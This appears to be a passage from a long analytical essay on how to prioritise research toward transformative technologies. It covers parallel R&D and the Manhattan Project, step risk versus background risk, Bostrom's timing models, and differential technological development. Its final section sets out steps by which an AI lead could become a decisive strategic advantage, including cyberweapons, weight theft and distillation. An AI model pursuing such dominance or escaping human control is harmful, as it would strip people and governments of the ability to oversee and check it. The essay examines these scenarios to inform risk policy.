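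Other measures from inside the companies are similarly mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a company can devote a lot of computing to a tool before knowing what it adds. In the companies' own evaluations, models beat people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but failed most of the complex debugging problems.

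Nearly all these figures show an increase, but as late as 2025 an influential METR study had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. None of the figures measures how much a better model speeds up the development of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues would like the companies to measure this with a randomised trial, giving some researchers a more capable model than others and comparing what the two groups get done.

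## One large bet or several

So far the planner has had a single project with a fixed chance of success. In practice, that chance depends on how much the planner spends and how many approaches they divide the money among.

Suppose there are two ways to build the capability. Each has a 60% chance of being feasible, and nobody can tell in advance whether it is. If an approach is feasible, spending x units of money on it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x), so the first unit gives a 63% chance of success and the second raises it only to 86%. The planner has 2 units to spend and needs only one approach to succeed.

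Putting both units into one approach succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.865, or 0.52. Putting one unit into each gives each a 0.6 × 0.632, or 0.379, chance of success, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.621², or 0.61. The 0.61 figure assumes that whether one approach is feasible is independent of whether the other is. If both depend on the same unproven idea, so that either both are feasible or neither is, splitting the effort also gives 0.52.

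The result is sensitive to what money buys:

| What a feasible approach needs | Both units on one approach | One unit on each |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, independent feasibility | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Diminishing returns, feasible or infeasible together | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Constant returns (success chance x/2), independent | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Increasing returns (success chance x²/4), independent | 0.60 | 0.28 |
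| At least 2 units, then certain success | 0.60 | 0 |

Splitting is better only in the first row, where returns diminish and the feasibility of each approach is independent of the other's. Diminishing returns alone are not enough here, because if the planner knew that both approaches were feasible, splitting and concentrating would each give 86%.

The last row is the clearest case for concentration, because two half-built reactors make no plutonium. But a threshold rules out a second approach only if the planner lacks the resources for both. With 4 units, the planner could fund both approaches fully and succeed with probability 0.84, compared with 0.6 for one.

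A deadline can create a threshold where there was none. If each of two approaches takes two units of work and the staff can do one unit a year, a planner with four years can finish one approach and then try the other. With two years, dividing the staff leaves both unfinished. A planner with more money than time would hire a second team instead. Economists studying military research in the 1950s were interested in that situation.

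### Parallel research

The American think tank RAND was then studying how the Air Force developed new weapons. Its economists objected to the habit of choosing one design at the outset and treating every alternative as wasteful duplication. Richard Nelson put this objection into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He used sequential-decision theory, which deals with choices that people can revise as they learn, to ask how many competing projects to run and when to drop them. In a 1961 journal article that developed the analysis, he warned that the model was too crude to give reliable numbers.

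Nelson's reasoning depends on the early stages of development usually being cheap and informative. First estimates of cost and performance are unreliable, so a manager can start several designs, watch the estimates improve, and cut the list before the expensive stages begin. The case for this approach is strongest when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* even allows for fully developing and testing several systems before choosing one to produce.

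The two-approach example leaves out this learning. Suppose that a trial using 0.1 units shows whether an approach is feasible. The planner tests both, then puts the remaining 1.8 units into one that passed. At least one passes with probability 0.84, so the overall chance of success is 0.84 × 0.835, or 0.70, which is higher than for either the single bet or the even split. Testing the second approach only if the first fails would raise the chance slightly, to 0.71. Testing both at once uses slightly more resources on average but saves time, which is why Nelson recommended parallel work when there is too little time to try alternatives in turn. With plenty of time, he preferred more background research before any development.

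Later work mostly refined these conditions. Abernathy and Rosenbloom, in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), argued that pursuing approaches in parallel gives better information for the final choice, as well as insurance against outright failure. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that the best number of approaches to support rises as the benefits grow and as each approach becomes less likely to succeed. The example is consistent with the second effect, since splitting raises the chance of success by 18% when each approach is 60% likely to be feasible and by 32% when each is 30% likely.

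RAND's research suggested that projects beyond the third or fourth add little. In the example, dividing the 2 units among three independent approaches gives 0.645, among four gives 0.66, and among an unlimited number would give only 0.70.

### The Manhattan Project

Nelson illustrated his argument with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project was an extreme case of concentration in its aim, but *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) shows that its managers spread their effort across several methods.

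They had little choice, because so much was unknown. In October 1942 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissile material a bomb would need. He expected a margin of error of 25 or 50%. The scientists told him their estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

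Two materials could sustain the chain reaction. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium was easier to separate chemically, but it had to come from reactors that nobody had yet built at scale, and its properties were almost unknown. The Manhattan Project pursued both, and built plants for two different ways of enriching uranium. James Conant, one of the science administrators in charge, explained in 1942 that the production methods under study looked equally promising, but one could turn out to be six months or a year faster than another. Dropping some of them early might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

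The Los Alamos laboratory, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, also worked on more than one bomb design. Its main effort went into a gun design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

Most of the work at Los Alamos had gone into a gun-type plutonium bomb, but in 1944 that plan failed. The first reactor-made plutonium had a spontaneous fission rate five times that of earlier samples, so the bomb would go off too early and fizzle. The uranium version still looked sound, but none of the enrichment methods was producing good enough uranium for it.

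Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Groves gave builders 90 days to complete a plant for thermal diffusion, a third enrichment method that the project had discarded at the start. Engineers then stopped treating the enrichment methods as competitors and fed the product of one into the next. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

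Lenfle concludes that the usual account of parallel research, in which a manager runs several projects and picks the winner, is too narrow. The managers also moved people between projects, combined methods and brought back one they had rejected. The 0.61 for the even split doesn't account for any of this, so the example probably understates the value of keeping alternatives open. Combining methods isn't always possible, though. It worked for enrichment because every process produced uranium, at different levels of purity.

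This is one famous success, so it is weak evidence about how often the method works. The first ballistic missile projects also mixed parallel trials with trial and error, according to a paper by Lenfle and a colleague quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). A planner who had bet everything on the uranium gun might have succeeded too, although that bet looked poor in the spring of 1944. The Manhattan Project also had almost unlimited resources. With 6 units instead of 2, the even split in the example gives 0.82 and the single bet gives 0.60, because once an approach has plenty of money, the main remaining risk is that it was never feasible. A small foundation can't copy Groves, who said that if one method was good and another promising, he would build both.

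The Manhattan Project clearly shows the difference between concentrating on a goal and concentrating on a method. The government put enormous resources into getting a bomb, and the managers spread those resources across different ways of getting one. Whether something counts as a goal or a method depends on who is planning. For an engineer at an AI company, advanced AI is the goal and different training techniques are methods, but for a planner who wants cures and clean energy, advanced AI is one method among several. The Manhattan Project therefore supports trying several routes to AI once somebody has chosen to pursue it, but gives no reason to choose AI over medical research. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AGI need another argument for that choice.

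### Local and majoritarian strategies

Some approaches need other people's cooperation as well as money. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy needs one project with enough talent, will and funding to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of the relevant actors to cooperate, such as most voters or most countries. A unanimous strategy fails if even one capable actor refuses, and he considered such strategies essentially impossible.

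In this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and giving it up altogether tends to require unanimity. Yudkowsky preferred local strategies where they were available, for three main reasons.

1. They are easier to carry out. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than bringing about a global political change, which takes decades and a good deal of luck.
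2. The first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might determine everything that follows. In that case a majority of well-behaved AI systems would come too late to help, and what matters is whether the first one is "Friendly", his word for an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest.
3. A plan for slow progress fails catastrophically if AI improves in a sudden jump. A plan for a sudden jump does little harm if progress turns out to be slow, since people can still switch to a majoritarian strategy.

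The first reason compares what the local strategy spends, a hundred million dollars, with what the majoritarian strategy achieves, a global political change. The fair comparison is between that political change and building a Friendly AI on the first attempt, before anyone else builds a careless one. Yudkowsky himself called this a technical challenge of extreme difficulty. If a hundred million dollars isn't enough to meet it, it doesn't matter how easy the money is to raise.

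The second reason is sound if there is a sudden jump. Without one, a single safe project leaves all the others running. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, adds that many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for robust control of their systems, and that a good strategy has to survive governments restricting or nationalising AI projects. A local strategy may not stay local for long if a government takes over the project.

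The third reason works for safety research, which is useful however fast AI develops. It works less well for a project to build the AI itself, which can teach and provoke competitors. Even warnings can have this effect. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a commenter sees a strong initial case that publicising the dangers of AI brought powerful AI closer, but also credits the publicity with helping to build the field of alignment.

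Yudkowsky's institute has since moved far from local strategies. *The Problem*, its introduction to the danger, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, and that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree it can be done safely. In the 2008 scheme, this is at least a majoritarian strategy, and perhaps close to a unanimous one. One commenter on *The Problem* objects that its conclusion relies on a very fast takeoff. If so, much the same expectation about speed has supported both a race to build the first safe system and a ban on building any. The choice between them depends mainly on how likely the local project is to succeed, and a planner who thinks that chance is very small should prefer even a difficult political campaign.

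### When a failed bet harms everyone

Spreading money across several approaches is attractive because a failed approach normally costs only what the planner spent on it. Uncoordinated spreading can still be wasteful. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models competing firms and finds that uncertainty justifies some duplicated research but that competition can produce too much. A more serious problem arises when a failed project can harm people who had no part in it.

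Suppose that each project in the example, whatever its budget, has an independent 10% chance of an accident that harms everyone and cancels any success. The single bet then succeeds safely with probability 0.47 and the even split with probability 0.50, but splitting raises the chance of an accident from 10% to 19%. The split is better only if the harm from an accident, on top of the lost success, is less than about a third of the value of success, and almost no one would rate the harm of a global catastrophe that low.

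The planner wants projects that succeed or fail for different reasons, because only one has to succeed. But a single accident is enough to lose, so the planner would rather the projects shared whatever accident risk they have. Two projects that would have an accident in exactly the same circumstances are no more dangerous than one.

The comparison also depends on where the danger comes from. If accident risk grows with spending, so that a half-sized project has a 5% chance of an accident, then two such projects have a 9.75% chance of at least one, and splitting adds nothing to the risk. If each project needs a fixed amount of safety work, splitting is worse than it first looked. When that amount is half a unit, the single bet has 1.5 units left for development and succeeds with probability 0.47, while the split leaves half a unit for each approach and succeeds with probability 0.42.

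Dewey argues that if each project carries some risk of ending civilisation, the chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of projects until something ends the period of risk. If each project carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving five is 59%, and the chance of surviving twenty is 12%. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

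Mistaken judgement can accumulate in the same way, even without an accident. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* describes a group of well-meaning actors, each able to take an action that none of them knows is harmful. The more actors decide alone, the more likely it is that one of them goes ahead. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the action is a good idea, five actors give a 41% chance that it happens. One of the entry's examples is the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia. The usual remedies are to deliberate first, decide as a group, or defer to the others.

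The Manhattan Project could make such a group decision about its parallel routes because Groves and Oppenheimer had the power to stop any of them. Lenfle considers powerful central management necessary for the method. Separate organisations have no such manager, so the case for several methods inside one project does not extend to several projects. We therefore can't use the arithmetic of parallel research alone to decide how many AI developers should compete or whether they should merge.

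The original reasoning still applies to protective work. A detector that misses a new virus in testing, or an alignment technique that fails in a contained experiment, wastes money but need not endanger anyone. If two safeguards each fail 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, and either one is enough to stop an accident, both fail only 9% of the time.

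## Which capability should come first

When planners choose which capability to prioritise, the defences people already have when it arrives may matter as much as what it can do. The same technology can be manageable with good defences and disastrous without them, so the most useful capability isn't necessarily the right one to develop first.

### The order of arrival

The best-known argument for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). A superintelligence could design defences against engineered viruses or against weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, but those technologies would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom also expects superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, which he considers fairly small, and to reduce many man-made ones.

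Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of ending civilisation when it arrives, and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, civilisation faces both risks and has a 72% chance of surviving (0.9 × 0.8). If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the chance is 80%. In this example, superintelligence should come first even though it is more dangerous.

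The argument fails if superintelligence is just as dangerous to build early as late but does nothing to reduce the risk from nanotechnology, since the chance is then 72% in either order. Nanotechnology should come first if safety researchers use the years in which others develop it to bring the risk from superintelligence below about 11%. The 2014 book includes this qualification and says that more time for safety work would probably lower the risk. The argument also concerns only the order of development, which could be achieved by delaying nanotechnology as well as by speeding up AI.

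### State risk and step risk in numbers

The choice between building superintelligence now and building it later involves a similar trade-off. While people wait, they remain exposed to state risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose these add up to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year, which over 50 years comes to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that building superintelligence now carries a step risk of 20%, and that success would end the state risks for good.

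Building now gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives a 90.5% chance of reaching the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch then goes well. So a 50-year delay improves survival only if it cuts the step risk below about 11.6%. With a starting risk p, a yearly background risk h and a delay of T years, the break-even risk is

1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − h)^T

Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

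| Change to the example | Step risk must fall below |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 15.9% |
| Background risk of 0.4% a year | 2.2% |
| Background risk of 0.5% a year | No reduction is enough |
| Delay of 10 years | 18.4% |
| Delay of 100 years | 2.3% |
| Starting risk of 10% | 0.5% |
| Starting risk of 50% | 44.7% |
| Superintelligence only halves the background risk | 15.9% |

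A high starting risk makes waiting easier to justify. If the starting risk is 50%, safety work during a 50-year delay has to remove only about a tenth of it to justify the wait, while at 10% it has to remove nearly all of it. Below 9.5%, the delay can't reduce the overall risk, because waiting 50 years is riskier than launching immediately.

Nobody knows the inputs well. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) for dangers other than AI come to roughly 9% over a century, or about 0.1% a year. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei objects that the risk of staying in our present condition may be higher than Bostrom assumed. She points to the "Great Filter", the name for whatever stops nearly all lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If part of the filter is still ahead of us, the coming centuries are more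 dangerous than we would guess from our history. An AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, so the fact that we see nothing spreading is better evidence of other dangers than of AI.

Estimates of the step risk vary even more. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in large surveys see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. The paper adopts 15% for catastrophe more broadly, including a permanent loss of human control. In the example, a planner facing a 15% starting risk should wait 50 years only if that lowers the risk to about 6%, and a planner facing a 5% starting risk shouldn't wait 50 years at all.

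Builders can also misjudge a danger badly. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a thermonuclear bomb expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15. If a planner put the step risk at 8% and underestimated it by the same factor, the actual risk would be 20%, which is enough to change the decision.

A fixed delay of 50 years is also a crude option, since people can launch as soon as further waiting stops helping. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the extra safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a planner who starts at 20% with a 0.2% annual background risk should wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of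 1.9%. If it removes only a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 18 years, but the risk at launch is still nearly 17% and waiting barely improves the overall chance of a safe launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

The discussion so far considers only whether humanity survives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead counts the remaining years of life of people alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He argues that for them, developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

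His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the size of the medical gain, and would be 33% if success added only 20 years.

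He then lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. Each year of waiting now costs about 2.5% of the people who hoped to benefit, since one in forty dies. The best delays in his model, for a range of starting risks, include these:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
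| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, but its own formula gives the larger figure.)

The delays are longest when safety work is slow but not useless, because fast work is soon finished and very slow work reduces the risk little during the wait. With a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, the best delay is eight months, and the launch then carries a risk of nearly 19%. The survival calculation with the same two inputs gave 22 years and 1.9%. Both answers come from essentially the same formula, but they differ because a year of waiting means the loss of 2.5% of the people now alive in the first calculation and a 0.2% chance of losing humanity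 in the survival calculation.

Discounting matters nearly as much. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little today, and the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%. Making life after a successful launch twice as good raises that limit to about 72%. The 97% figure, which critics quote most, is therefore a poor summary of the paper.

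Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it as an assistant. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% per year for the first 0.3 years, 25% per year for the next year, and 5 or 10% per year for the five years after that. The best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

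This result depends heavily on the assumed schedule. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points when safety progress slows in the model. If researchers found no burst of easy safety work after reaching AGI, the case for hurrying towards it and then pausing would be much weaker. Bostrom also models safety tests, which make a modest difference. In a scenario with AGI five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

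In *Full speed ahead!*, one of the strong replies to the paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations and consent, and counts well-being instead of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched such an AI.

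Several commenters in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* make the related complaint that the choice of ethical view determines the answer in advance. One considers what would follow if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case with a 20% starting risk, Bostrom's formula then gives a delay of almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. A fairly small concern for future generations would therefore overturn the recommendation to hurry.

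Other commenters argue that superintelligence is not the only way to avoid dying at the usual age, since ordinary biotechnology might extend lives, or people might preserve their brains in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agrees in the discussion that progress on either would justify a longer wait. His paper includes a version of the model in which death rates fall sharply before launch, and in one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, so the paper can't show how these alternatives compare with superintelligence. Another objection is that the models treat death as the worst outcome. If a misaligned or badly controlled AI could make people's lives worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower at every point.

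Bostrom defends himself by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and rejects the case for slowing AI that other writers have built on Bostrom's earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*.

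The paper establishes that each year of delay means some 60 million deaths, which anyone who favours waiting should count. It also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into secret programmes. But it doesn't show that those deaths outweigh the risk to everyone who might live later, because it doesn't make that comparison.

### Other candidates for priority

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which molecule-sized machines would build products by placing atoms exactly where the design requires. This would help with all of our planner's goals. It could make medical devices smaller than a cell, cheap solar panels and far better sensors. It could also produce weapons in enormous numbers, and machines that copy themselves might spread out of control. Drexler expected somebody to develop it eventually, and wanted cooperating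 democracies to do so first and build defences. Another drawback of starting with this capability is that it would produce much faster computers, which would bring advanced AI closer without making it safer.

Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler now puts AI first and treats atomically precise manufacturing as something AI will help to achieve. He envisions AI as a collection of systems that each do a limited task under human direction, not a single agent with its own goals. If he is right that such a collection can reach superintelligent levels, the step risk is smaller than the risk assumed in most of the numbers above.

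Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, and Robin Hanson has argued that it could well arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. An emulated scientist could work at high speed in a thousand copies, so emulation would speed up nearly all research, as AI might. Its main advantage over AI is that emulations would have human motives. But owners could copy, coerce or delete emulated people, and a partial understanding of the brain might let someone build a brain-like AI without human values. Emulations would also probably build superintelligence, so people would face two transitions. As in the nanotechnology example, if emulation carries a 10% risk, it lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 11%.

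Human cognitive enhancement has more support among people who fear AI most. As Bostrom notes, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on superintelligence and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition later. Smarter people would help with medicine, energy and alignment, and alignment may benefit more than most fields because it leaves less room for trial and error. They would also be better at designing weapons and AI. Genetic enhancement could harm the children it was meant to help, or give a lasting advantage to the families and countries that could afford it.

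It is also slow, since children whose parents chose their genes today would not be ready for research for about 25 years. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, waiting that long carries a total risk of almost 5%, so the enhanced researchers would have to bring a 20% step risk below about 16% for the wait to reduce overall risk. This seems a modest requirement only if nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime.

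That condition is the main argument for better means of coordination, such as reliable ways to verify treaties, share warnings and settle disputes. Coordination would make it easier to prevent wars, respond to pandemics and hold back any technology that is not yet safe. Enhancement and emulation probably both need it if they are to arrive before AI. Drexler, one of its advocates, proposes "structured transparency", in which inspectors learn specific facts, such as whether a rival is preparing an attack, without seeing everything else. A dictatorship could use the same tools, and Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism.

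Coordination would do little for cures or clean energy by itself, so it is a weak candidate in the benefit version of the strategy. It may still be the best first step of the four alternatives, because it is the only one that gives the others time to work. But no laboratory can build it alone, since it depends on many separate institutions and techniques, and on governments that want to use them.

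### Putting protective technologies first

The remaining position is that no general capability should have priority. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term survival or potential, Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology many people wanted, but thought funders and governments could influence which technologies came first. He recommended that they do so, an approach he called differential technological development. With nanotechnology, for example, he thought defences should be in place before many countries could attack with it.

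Developing capabilities in the right order reduces risk by shortening the time a danger exists without its remedy. Suppose a new tool for making viruses adds a 2% risk of catastrophe a year until a good detection system is ready three years later. The total risk is about 5.9%. Finishing the detection system a year earlier lowers it to about 4%, and so does delaying the dangerous tool by a year. A planner can reduce the risk without stopping either technology, provided someone can tell which is dangerous and which is protective.

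Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the dangerous one less likely to go wrong, as better containment does for a virus laboratory. A defensive technology limits the damage, as vaccines do. A substitute provides the same benefit at lower risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal. Substitutes are easy to overlook, but they may meet less resistance because nobody has to give up the benefit.

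Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more decentralised form of the approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. He opposes speeding up everything, and he opposes letting one group control the most powerful AI. His proposal is weakest against a very fast takeoff, because air filters and secure software take years to spread. He has since suggested that governments should also be able to cut the world's computing power temporarily in an emergency.

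*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt and published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the same thinking to AI itself. It argues for speeding up particular uses of AI that would reduce existential risk. Some, such as forecasting systems, would improve judgement. Others would help people negotiate and verify agreements. A third group would address specific dangers, for example by automating alignment research or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Funders can speed up this work by collecting training data, building the surrounding software or paying for computing power, even if they have no influence over the underlying models.

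The most serious objection is that protective and dangerous uses are hard to separate. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Research on how viruses escape vaccines can help people design better vaccines or viruses that evade them. A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts investment and speeds up AI development.

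Even a technique that only improves safety can do harm by changing what developers choose to do. Suppose a company will accept a 15% risk of catastrophe but not a 20% risk. A technique that lowers the risk from 20% to 15% leads the company to build a system it would not otherwise have built. Binder raises this possibility for selfish actors who value their own survival. They accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk.

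Supporters reply that the approach needs only a reasonable guess that a project helps defence more than attack, not a clean division between the two. Some cases are fairly clear, such as better ventilation, which protects against both engineered and natural viruses and is hard to turn into a weapon. For tools that help both attackers and defenders, timing and access can determine who benefits. For example, the people who maintain important software could get the flaw-finding program a few months before everyone else. Drexler adds that inspectors could verify whether a country's new systems are defensive, though this would be difficult if the same factories could switch to making weapons.

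These replies are convincing for air filters but much less so for alignment, where the effect on the pace of AI is hard to judge even in hindsight. Better defences would help prevent catastrophe and make each year of waiting less harmful, but they would not cure most diseases or supply clean energy. A planner who funded them first would still have to decide later whether to build a general capability. If others are going to build advanced AI soon anyway, the immediate choice is among protective tools that can be ready before it arrives.

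## When a technological lead becomes a decisive advantage

Concentrating on one capability to gain a decisive advantage requires a lasting lead, but the leading AI developers are usually only weeks or months apart. How fast capability grows during that gap largely determines whether the leader could dominate the rest.

### Head start and takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the leader is months ahead, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. It may then have enough time to deal with any potential competitor and establish a singleton. If takeoff lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

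Suppose capability doubles every D months and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/D) times the rival's.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | About 17 million |

If takeoff means a thousandfold rise in capability, it takes about ten doublings, which would last ten years at the slowest rate in the table and five months at the fastest. A project with a three-month lead would finish before its rival began only if capability doubled every nine days or so. But a decisive advantage may not require finishing that early. If capability doubles every half month, a project with the same lead is 60% of the way through its takeoff, and 64 times more capable than its rival, when the rival's takeoff starts.

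The leader may also be unable to pull away until its AI contributes most of its own further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, calls this point the "crossover". Before then, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence 7* that this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as quickly.

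### From a capability ratio to power

A project that is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival may still be weak compared with the rest of the world. Readers in Grace's group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a gain of that size would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a 64-fold gain would make the team equivalent to a $64 billion organisation, about the size of a large company.

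Another reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought a firm that became so rich was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. He allowed for one exception, in which AI research suddenly became far more important than other resources. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely unless the change took people by surprise.

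To turn a capability ratio into dominance, the leader has to get through roughly four steps:

1. It uses its AI to speed up its own research, so that its lead grows. Rivals can limit this by copying what it publishes or stealing what it keeps secret.
2. It applies that research to new weapons, or to breaking into other countries' computer systems. Rivals can disconnect important systems or use their own, slightly older AI to find the flaws first.
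3. It produces weapons in large numbers. This takes factories, materials and trained people, however good the designs are.
4. It prevents rivals from building the same things. A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes much the same sequence, in which the leader interferes with its adversaries' AI development as soon as its own lead is large enough. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* distinguishes a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms an enemy's systems from a broad gain in science and industry. A purely software-based wonder weapon might shorten the sequence by skipping the third step. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking what materials any proposed route needs and how long the actor must control the AI. For example, a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium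 or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

Theft is probably the easiest way to shrink a lead. A thief who copies a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't have to repeat the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It reports that people generally place AI companies at level two or three. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on the answers of a better one, which may require only ordinary paid access.

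Slow production makes theft more damaging. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon in one month and takes 18 months to build the factory, so that production starts in month 19. A rival that is a year behind and develops the weapon on its own starts production in month 31. If the rival instead steals the design in month 4 and builds its factory just as fast, it starts in month 22. The theft cuts the leader's head start in production from twelve months to three, so the leader has only three months of output to fight with before the rival starts producing its own weapons.

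### Growth inside one project or across the economy

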